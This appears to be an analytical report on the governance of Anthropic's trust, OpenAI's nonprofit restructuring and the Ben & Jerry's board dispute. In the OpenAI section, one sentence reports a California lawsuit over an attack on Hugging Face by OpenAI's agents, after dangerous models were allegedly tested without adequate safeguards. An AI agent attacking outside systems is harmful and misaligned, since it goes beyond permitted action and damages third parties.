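Anthropic has mostly protected the trust from investors, but only by giving more power to the founders, whom the trust oversees. They include Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's two most senior managers. The founders could stop investors from removing the trust because it had become too expensive, but the public's votes might not be enough to save it if the founders wanted to remove it themselves.

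In that dispute, the trust can remove the directors it elected at any time and elect new ones, and a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive. The trust can also refuse, through its directors, to put a hostile charter amendment to a vote. The outcome then depends on whether the founders and employees can act without the board, and on who acts first. A trust that had left a seat empty would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to find a willing director during the dispute.

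The founders may well protect the trust better than investors would. They chose to create it and have promised to give away most of their wealth, so they have less to gain from a higher share price than most executives. But founders might resent oversight for reasons other than money. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. Managers who sincerely believe that will see a trust that asks them to slow down as a danger to the mission. This is the "moral seduction" that Moore and colleagues described, though the temptation here is winning the race rather than getting rich.

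The trust will be tested most when the founders and investors want the same thing and only the trust objects. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes if the public benefit becomes costly. In no publicly known case has the trust opposed Anthropic's founders on something expensive, so the structure's record so far is weak evidence of whether the trust can be overridden.

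Investors without votes have other kinds of influence, through financing and supply. After the listing and a private sale alongside it, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, all in Class N, before a small dilution from extra shares. Google had also promised up to $10 billion of further financing, subject to conditions, and several other shareholders supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Zinner reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year.

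Zinner adds that such contracts don't prove that a supplier has ever pressed Anthropic to do anything. Still, a company that owes payments of that size is less free to delay a product, whoever elects its directors, so the trust can protect itself from investors' votes more easily than from this financial pressure.

### Should investors be able to end a trust?

Some scholars think Anthropic was right to give investors a way to end its trust. A 2026 paper by the law professor Jesse Fried compares Anthropic with OpenAI and, according to Fortune, treats Anthropic as the better model. Both companies put a body with a mission in control of a public benefit corporation, and neither has removed the tension between mission and profit. For Fried, the important difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust.

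There is a good case for such an override. Trustees who choose their own successors answer to nobody, and they can become incompetent, eccentric or dishonest like anyone else. If they are wrong about what benefits humanity, a permanent trust makes the mistake permanent. A high threshold keeps investors from using the override over ordinary disagreements. Investors also have enough money at stake to watch the trustees, which absent parties cannot do. They may also accept lower returns if they know they could override a disastrous guardian.

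The last point now looks weaker. Investors paid about $81 billion in Anthropic's public offering, excluding some extra shares, for stock that gave them almost no control. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock in its registration statement that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Demand for Anthropic's shares was exceptional, and a less desirable company might have had to offer more. But founders who claim that nobody will invest without an override should have to provide evidence.

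A more basic objection is that investors will tend to remove trusts that cost them money, whether those trusts do their job badly or well. Suppose that one trust approves everything managers want, while another blocks a profitable product because it is dangerous to outsiders. Investors have no reason to remove the first, although it has failed, and they may be close to unanimous in wanting to remove the second for doing its job.

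Both sides agree that investors would be right to end a trust that damages the company without making anyone safer, and that making such a trust permanent would do harm. Whether an override is worthwhile depends on how common these cases are compared with those where a trust holds the company back for good reason, and there are too few trusts like Anthropic's to estimate this. For a company whose products could cause a catastrophe, wrongly removing a good trust seems worse than keeping a clumsy one, because a clumsy trust mostly costs money that the company can earn again.

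An override can also weaken a trust without being used. If trustees believe that a $50 billion loss would unite shareholders against them, they may avoid any decision that would cost that much. They might even be right to avoid it, if they would otherwise lose the trust altogether. To outsiders, the trust and the company would simply appear to agree.

Supporters of an override could reply that a trust can still be changed even if it is permanent on paper. OpenAI's nonprofit had no investor override like Anthropic's, and the company still renegotiated its structure. Fortune reports a prediction that OpenAI might go back to the attorneys general for new terms if its structure kept its shares from getting a good price. Investors who have no formal way to remove a guardian may look for an informal one, and an override with a published threshold at least makes the attempt visible.

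That argument supports openness as much as investor control, and Anthropic has been slow to be open. Its trust operated for more than three years under an agreement that outsiders could not read. The change at the listing also weakens Fried's case. An override held by independent investors could discipline a trust that had grown too close to managers, at least when that closeness cost the investors money. If the founders and their employees now hold the override, the trust has to worry about being dismissed by the people it oversees, and investors have lost the power Fried valued.

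A better rule would separate replacing trustees from abolishing the trust. A large majority of shareholders could remove trustees who had failed, but an outside body would choose the new ones, and the trust's share would keep all its powers. A year's delay between the vote and the removal, during which the trustees could publish their side, would make it harder to use the rule to force through a single product. The delay would do investors little harm if the trustees really were incompetent, because the case against them would be just as strong a year later.

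## What became of the OpenAI nonprofit's power over the company?

Unlike Anthropic's trust so far, OpenAI's nonprofit has had a damaging public fight with its company's founders. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Hardly anyone disputed the board's legal right to do this, but it reinstated him four days later. Over the next two years, OpenAI tried to end the nonprofit's control, then settled with two state attorneys general on a narrower version of it.

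### The board's powers in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the nonprofit's board still ran the whole organisation. The board could dismiss the chief executive, stop a product, and decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

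Investors had no vote, and their profits were capped. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

The board chose its own members, and in November 2023 it had six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four members could remove the chief executive without consulting investors.

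The board publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Toner gave some in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. OpenAI said that he held the fund as a temporary arrangement and had no financial interest in it.

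Some of the board's case against Altman came from inside the company. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors had a source of information other than the chief executive, but they depended on two of his senior colleagues for it.

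### From dismissal to return

- On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman then resigned. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.
- Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night it instead hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.
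- Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Murati and Sutskever.
- Late on Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

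The departing directors did get something in exchange. Altman and Brockman did not immediately return to the board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

### Why the board gave way

The nonprofit controlled a company that was worth little without its staff. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so it could have hired the staff and continued their work. If the directors had held out, they might have kept full legal control of a company with almost no employees.

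A threat by 700 people to resign is usually hard to believe, because each of them needs another job and would prefer somebody else to go first. Microsoft solved both problems by assuring the employees, according to their letter, that it had jobs for everyone who wanted to come.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Signing the letter had almost no downside for employees, and his return could be worth a lot to them. For example, if an employee hoped to sell $2 million of shares and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead with Altman back but only a 40% chance without him, his return would raise the employee's expected proceeds from $800,000 to $1.8 million.

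Many employees also admired Altman, or thought the board had been reckless and had explained itself badly. The signatures don't show which of these motives led people to sign. They also don't show what people privately thought, since colleagues could see who had signed and who hadn't.

The directors could have waited until the share sale was complete, when employees would have had less to lose. They could also have prepared Microsoft and senior staff, and published some evidence on the first day. But consulting widely would probably have alerted Altman, and Toner has said the directors feared he would do everything he could to stop them if he found out. A guardian that wants to dismiss a popular chief executive will often be unable to seek the support it needs beforehand without warning the executive.

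### What the outside review found

The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board and reported in March 2024. According to Stokel-Walker's summary, it concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It criticised them for acting hastily and for not hearing his side first. Altman then rejoined the board.

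These findings call for caution because OpenAI published only a summary of the report, and the firm's client was a board that had taken office in the deal to bring Altman back. But the findings fit the former directors' account quite well. Toner said the board could no longer believe what Altman told it. That breakdown in trust is also a safety problem for a board that relies on the chief executive to tell it whether a product is safe. The review does count against the popular theory that the directors had discovered a dangerous new model.

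Toner and McCauley later argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot govern themselves under pressure to make a profit and that governments must regulate them. But the board may have failed because it was inexperienced, and better-prepared directors might have won. There has been no second attempt to test this.

The episode was erosion, because three directors lost their seats after using their powers. It doesn't show that their replacements served the managers. The nonprofit kept every legal right it had held on 16 November, but its next directors knew what had happened to the last ones who used the right to remove the chief executive, the most important of those rights.

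### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes the announcement, under which a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares.

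The main worry about Anthropic's trust is that somebody could override it without its consent. OpenAI didn't need to override its nonprofit, because the nonprofit's own board was ready to agree. Altman was on that board, and almost all the other members had joined since his return. If a guardian can give up its own powers, keeping them depends on its members' willingness to do so.

The obstacle was charity law, which gives the attorneys general of Delaware and California authority over the nonprofit. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Former OpenAI employees and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of charities, unions and foundations, campaigned against the deal.

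On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

Managers may have had their own reason to like the new plan. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk. The nonprofit's power over the company's board can restrain managers, but if most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal to the company, it mainly protects managers from the largest shareholders.

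### What the nonprofit held before and after

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first plan and the outcome.

| | Before | First plan (December 2024) | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Full | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Limited to choosing directors, safety and security decisions, and certain major changes |
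| Profit caps | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | None | None |
| Share of the company | About 2%, according to a 2023 report | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more |
| Appointment of the company's directors | The nonprofit's own board ran the company | No special right | Sole right to appoint; a right to remove that it shares with other shareholders |
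| Safety decisions | Nonprofit decided | Company would decide | Nonprofit has a right of approval |
| Purpose that directors must serve | The mission first | A balance of mission and profit, at best | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |

Whether the nonprofit got a good price for giving up the profit caps depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps together would have let investors and employees take $4.9 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received 2% of payouts until they reached that limit and everything afterwards. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.25 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $25 billion under the old terms and $325 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $5.1 trillion under the old terms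 and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either set of terms if payouts totaled about $6.6 trillion.

This leaves out the warrant and any dilution, and the $4.9 trillion is a made-up figure because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. But the nonprofit clearly gave up its claim to the returns from an enormous success in exchange for a much larger share of the returns from an ordinary one. The caps were meant for an enormous success, when a few investors might otherwise own much of the benefit of AGI.

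### The attorneys general's conditions

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exercises its control through a special share called Class N. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but that is the non-voting stock of its business partners.) California Attorney General's Office (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware obtained very similar ones. As long as the Foundation holds Class N, the company needs its written approval to:

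- change the company's mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock, or, with an exception for Class B stock, create other shares that vote on the election of directors;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm, "including by way of merger or otherwise".

The last phrase closes the gap that led preferred shareholders to lose their case in Delaware in 1989. Together, these terms block most of the ways owners could weaken a guardian against its will.

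Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the other shareholders' votes (66.7 ÷ 74). It would need about 86% if new shares reduced the Foundation's stake to 22%, and only two-thirds if the Foundation sold all its shares. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors after such a sale, as Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, but its appointees would be easier to remove.

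Even then, shareholders could not choose the replacements. The Foundation could appoint people with the same views, so the removal power is more useful for intimidating individual directors than for taking over the board.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than that of directors at an ordinary public benefit corporation, who must balance the two. But it does not cover every decision that affects the public. For example, directors deciding whether to lobby against an AI law may still weigh the effect on profits, unless the lobbying counts as a safety issue.

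The mission is also vague. Fortune (2026) quotes the governance scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who objects that neither the Foundation's nor the company's mission explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. Delaware's announcement describes the mission as including the safe development of AGI, and the company must publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles that does discuss safety. The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But Not For Private Gain notes that the certificate of incorporation doesn't contain this promise, so it does not legally bind the company. A director who sincerely believes that faster AI benefits humanity could approve a risky release and claim to have considered only the mission.

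The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a material cut in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count. The notice period gives the state time to go to court but no veto. The memorandum protects the Foundation from almost all outsiders, but it leaves the decision to give up the Class N rights entirely to the Foundation's own board.

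### Who sits on the two boards

The Foundation's board has had eleven members since September 2026, and nine of them also make up the company's board. Not For Private Gain lists the commercial ties of the ten directors who were in office before then.

| Foundation director | On the company's board? | Commercial tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
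| Sam Altman | Yes | Chief executive; invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
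| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No, but may observe | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No, but may observe | Joined after the list |

The attorneys general require a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Eight of the nine are independent by the narrowest test, because only Altman is a manager, but five of those eight have a commercial tie. The company's board itself decides whether a tie compromises a director's judgment, and OpenAI has not published which directors it considers independent.

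Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Their companies are important enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models has good reason to want them secure, so these directors may be demanding about some risks. They have much less reason to worry about harm to non-customers, and they might want early access or good terms from the managers they oversee.

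*OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the settlement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all personally owned shares in Cerebras. The critics call this part of a pattern of self-dealing. Because of the conflict of interest, outsiders need to know who approved the deal and whether the directors who owned shares took part. The conflict doesn't prove that the contract was bad, and OpenAI may have needed the chips.

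Co-option, the measure that Coles and colleagues used for ordinary companies, is also high. When Altman became chief executive in 2019, only D'Angelo among the Foundation's other ten current directors was already on the board. Nine of the eleven are therefore co-opted, or 82%, compared with an average of 47% in the American companies they studied. But that average came from boards in ordinary times, and OpenAI's old board collapsed in a crisis. The directors who agreed to Altman's return had some say in choosing the first replacements, and Christiano is not an obvious choice for a manager who wants little oversight.

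Christiano's appointment also helped meet a Delaware requirement. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board, including the safety committee's chair. Until September, Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't on it. Christiano joined about seven weeks before the deadline.

California's wording is slightly different. It requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board ("NFP" is the nonprofit). If "current" means in office in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board, and hiring Christiano does not satisfy the condition. If it means in office at the deadline, his appointment satisfies it. The second reading seems more natural and matches Delaware's wording. Even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement,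 though "just barely".

The two readings lead to different boards. Moving an existing director off the company's board would have reduced the overlap, but adding Christiano left all nine dual directors in place. A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so he and Kolter need four of those nine to win any vote. To manage the conflict, the settlement requires dual directors to attend yearly training on their separate duties, which the company's own compliance officer helps provide.

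### How much compliance outsiders can check

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met, including the Foundation's retention of Class N and the safety committee's power to halt releases. It presumed OpenAI was keeping another eight, mainly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It saw possible breaches of three: considering only the mission on safety issues, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The remaining four were partly met, unclear or not yet due.

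These are campaigners' ratings, and OpenAI might dispute the doubtful ones. The presumptions are more informative because they show that the public cannot verify most of the settlement. The attorneys general meet regularly with OpenAI and may know a great deal.

The memorandum gives the Foundation more power to obtain resources from the company than it seems to have used. If the two organisations disagree about what support the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. If the safety committee is short of staff, that is most likely because the Foundation's directors have not insisted on more. Nine of those directors also sit on the board of the company they would be asking.

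California has sued both OpenAI and the Foundation that was supposed to oversee it, seeking to hold them responsible for the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### OpenAI's case for the new structure

OpenAI presents the restructuring as a gain for the nonprofit, and its financial argument is strong. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing, which shows that the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. This comparison overstates the gain, because the $14 million leaves out the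 nonprofit's old right to all profits above the caps. Still, that right might never have paid anything, and the Foundation can start spending its new wealth now.

The OpenAI Foundation also argues that the attorneys general "helped strengthen the governance framework", and that members willing to challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. Jennings, who negotiated the terms, likewise said they reinforce guardrails.

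One can make this case more forcefully than OpenAI does. In 2023 the nonprofit had total control, but when its directors stopped trusting Altman, they took the drastic step of firing him, and employees' jobs and savings seemed to depend on the result. Employees have much less reason to revolt when a safety committee delays one model for a few weeks, and the committee has already delayed releases without provoking a revolt. A guardian may therefore protect the public better with a limited power it is willing to use than with total control it is afraid to use again. The directors in 2023 also had no twice-yearly meetings with an attorney general and no written duty to ignore shareholders' interests when judging safety.

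The nonprofit's board could already delay a product before the restructuring, which made that power explicit but removed the nonprofit's control over nearly everything else. The settlement is a large improvement on the December 2024 plan, and Not For Private Gain agrees. Compared with the 2019 structure, though, the nonprofit has lost authority and gained money and supervision by the states. How good that exchange was depends mostly on whether the attorneys general stay interested, because the Foundation's own board has so little independence from the company.

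The leverage of November 2023 remains, because employees can still leave and the company still needs outside money and computing power. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the share sale that helped bring Altman back. The settlement does not prevent employees from sending another letter like the one they signed in 2023.

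### The planned stock market listing

A public listing would bring OpenAI new owners and new pressure. The company filed confidentially for one in June 2026 and said it had not decided on the timing. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work still to do on safety. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the listing is now planned for the first half of 2027.

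The same article reports that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. A company that struggles to sell shares has more reason to offer buyers better terms, which in OpenAI's case could include a weaker nonprofit. Anthropic's successful listing suggests that such concessions aren't always necessary, since its investors accepted very little control.

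The Foundation would have to approve any change of that kind in writing, and California would get its 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive a listing, and the Foundation to publish any approval it gives. Bracy's coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to make OpenAI disclose how the nonprofit's control could affect investors. Disclosure might also help the public, since investors will want to know which "safety and security decisions" the Foundation can block, and OpenAI's charter does not define them.

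## How did Ben & Jerry's lose its independent directors?

OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general is barely a year old, so nobody knows how well its written protections will last. Those at Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice-cream maker, date from 2000, when Unilever, a British consumer goods company, bought the company for $326 million and agreed to leave a mostly independent board in charge of the brand's social mission, with no end date. The arrangement worked for about two decades, but then all six remaining independent directors lost their seats within a few weeks.

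### What the merger agreement promised

Ben Cohen, who founded the company with Jerry Greenfield in 1978, made the full agreement public when he submitted it to a court in *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

The agreement set up a board of eleven: seven independent directors, two members chosen by an organisation called Meadowbrook Lane, one chosen by Unilever, and the chief executive. The independent directors served one-year terms, and each year a majority of those still in office named the candidates for their seats. Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect those candidates. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

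The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark, if a majority reasonably judged that doing so would damage the essentials of the brand.

Unilever kept control of finances, operations and everything else that the agreement did not assign to the board. If the two sides couldn't agree on the annual business plan, Unilever decided. It also chose, paid and dismissed the chief executive, although it first had to consult a committee of the board in good faith. Unilever's control over the chief executive mattered a great deal later, because the board's clearest powers were to block actions. To publish a statement or run a campaign, the board needed the cooperation of a chief executive whose job depended on Unilever.

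The agreement also listed who could enforce each promise, apart from the companies that signed it:

| Promise | Who decides | Who else may sue |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the social mission and the brand | The board | Nobody |
| Choosing and removing independent directors | The independent directors | Anyone on the board just before the breach, or a nominee whom the company refused to appoint |
| Choosing and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting | Nobody |
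| Yearly charitable payments | A formula sets the amount and the board allocates it | Nobody |
| A one-time gift of at least $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | Fixed in the agreement | The foundation |
| Limits on job cuts, a base in Vermont, a "liveable wage", a fund for socially minded businesses | Mostly fixed in the agreement | Two named directors, acting together, with Unilever paying reasonable legal fees |

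Two directors, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, could enforce only the promises in the last row and a few others about staff benefits. They had no right to sue over the social mission. Food Online (2000) made their power sound broader at the time, reporting that two directors could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it violated the agreement.

### Two decades of ordinary disputes

Much of what is known about the quiet years comes from one side. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and the former directors say the board kept a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, from closing, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ingredients. Over 24 years, the foundation received more than $68 million from Unilever, or about $2.8 million a year. The brief also quotes Ronald Soiefer, then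 a senior Unilever lawyer, on why the board would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

These disputes mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's made its own ice cream. Unilever could accept the cost as part of owning an unusual brand, but the next dispute affected Unilever itself.

### The West Bank decision and the 2022 settlement

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The independent directors say Unilever at first supported the decision, and that one of its senior executives, Kevin Havelock, voted for it as a member of the board. But the Israeli distributor, Avi Zinger, sued over the end of a 34-year business relationship, and investors sued Unilever for allegedly misleading them about the decision.

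In 2022 Unilever sold the rights to the Ben & Jerry's brand in Israel and the occupied territory to Zinger without the board's consent. According to Fortune (2022), Unilever said it had the right to make the deal, which had already closed. The board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees voting against.

The agreement was weak on this point. The board could veto licensing decisions by the chief executive, but Unilever had made this deal itself, and it had held an international licence for the brand since 2000. The directors could argue from a separate clause that barred Unilever from preventing Ben & Jerry's from carrying out its obligations. The two sides settled in December 2022, before any final judgment.

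The settlement looked like a victory for the board. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and get its approval for decisions that affected the mission. It also agreed to give $5 million to organisations that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose. A later amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

The two sides soon fought over these promises too. The directors say Unilever refused to fund some of the groups Mittal chose, including Human Rights Watch, because it considered them anti-Israel. They also say it blocked a December 2023 statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and three more statements about Gaza over the next six months. They sued again in November 2024, and say Unilever then blocked a post for President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Unilever denies censoring the brand.

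### Replacing the chief executive

The directors allege that Unilever pressured David Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's. They say Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business and now runs Magnum, told Stever in February 2024 to "fix your board" or lose his job. A year later, they say, another Unilever executive advised him to limit the board's access to management, which would have made it harder for the directors to learn what the company was doing.

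In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it planned to replace Stever, and gave it four days to respond. Unilever maintains that Stever resigned voluntarily. The directors argue that Unilever made the decision before consulting them, which would breach the agreement. But Unilever could have replaced Stever even if it had consulted them properly, because the agreement gave the board a right to be heard but no veto. When Stever left, the board lost the manager who was most willing to work with it.

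Greenfield resigned that September. In a letter that Fortune (2025) quoted, he said that the independence he and Cohen had negotiated was gone.

### From eight board members to two

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business on 6 December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping 19.9% of the shares. The directors say Magnum had assured investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within ten days, it adopted new rules that emptied the independent seats:

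1. Magnum limited board members to nine years and counted the years they had already served. This disqualified Mittal, who had joined in 2008, as well as Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson. Mittal had to leave at once and the other two by the end of the year.
2. It required the other three independent directors to accept a new code of conduct, and they refused. They objected that the code would give Magnum control over their personal phones and social media. The wording they quote lets Magnum review and collect devices used for its business. They were suing the company at the time, so they had an obvious reason not to agree.
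3. It rejected a new director. The independent directors had nominated Chris Miller, who used to run the brand's activism. They say Magnum's chief executive called the appointment "excellent news", but days later the company said it was invalid under bylaws that it had adopted after the appointment and applied retroactively.
4. It changed the quorum rule, which sets who must be present for a valid meeting, so that the board could meet without any independent director.

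The independent directors asked a judge for a quick ruling to stop the removals (DiNapoli, 2025). By late January, six of the eight board members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Both remaining members had links to the parent company or Unilever, and one was the chief executive Unilever had chosen to replace Stever.

### Removed or disqualified?

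Magnum mainly argues that it did not remove anybody. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* reports Magnum's claim that the directors became ineligible, some for serving too long and others, including Mittal, for misconduct or a breach of policy. In Birchall (2026), *'They ain't got no soul'*, a spokesperson says that the nine-year limit applies across Magnum's business and that three directors "chose to make themselves ineligible" by refusing to sign the code.

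The merger agreement bars an "Ineligible Director" from the board, but the term covers only people who were already on the board in April 2000 and who obstructed or publicly disparaged the sale to Unilever. Mittal joined eight years later, so the term cannot apply to her. To disqualify her, Magnum therefore needed a right to add new grounds.

It claims that the power to change the bylaws gives it that right. The agreement is unclear about who holds this power. The company's charter lets the board amend the bylaws. A list of reserved matters leaves bylaw changes to Unilever's American subsidiary "and the Company Board", and refers to another section for how the two should divide their responsibilities. That section requires bylaws that carry out the agreement, but doesn't say who may change them afterwards. It does give Unilever control of anything not assigned to the board.

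The directors answer that it doesn't matter who controls the bylaws, because a company cannot use them to take away a right it granted by contract. They cite an 1879 New York decision. They seem to have the better argument on term limits, because a promise not to remove directors would be worth very little if the owner could disqualify any of them with a new rule. Magnum also argues that, because of bylaw changes made in 2022, the directors gave up their right to object. The directors reply that those changes contained no term limits.

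Magnum's position on the code of conduct is stronger. The agreement requires every board member to abide by the "Unilever Code of Business Conduct". It doesn't specify whether this means the 2000 code or the code as later amended, or what happens to a director who refuses. The directors say they accepted the 2000 version in the 2022 settlement and never agreed to any other. But they had accepted in principle that the owner's code applied to them, and the clause didn't limit what the owner could put in that code.

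The merger agreement also has no rule for filling the independent seats once all of them are empty. New candidates had to come from a majority of the independent directors "then in office", and none were left. In August 2026 Ben & Jerry's announced that it had selected three new independent directors. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, reports that Cohen called the additions improper. A company spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the right governance under the merger agreement.

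The new directors have backgrounds in environmental and social justice, civil rights, economic equity and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). They may care about the mission as much as their predecessors did. But the company they are supposed to oversee gave them their seats, which the 2000 agreement was written to prevent.

### How the foundation lost its funding

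The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which gives grants to social causes, depended on yearly payments that started at $1.1 million and rose with prices and ice cream sales. Unilever guaranteed the payments for only ten years. After that, they continued unless the foundation's activities and performance stopped being "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". From about 2010, the foundation's income therefore depended partly on Unilever's judgment of its work.

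In April 2025, five months after the directors filed their second lawsuit, Unilever demanded the first audit of the foundation in 24 years. It then withheld most of the money due in May until the audit ended. In December, the foundation says, Magnum threatened to stop paying unless the trustees accepted term limits and restrictions on criticising Magnum. The original agreement let the company object to trustees who disparaged Ben & Jerry's, its products or its management, but did not mention the parent company.

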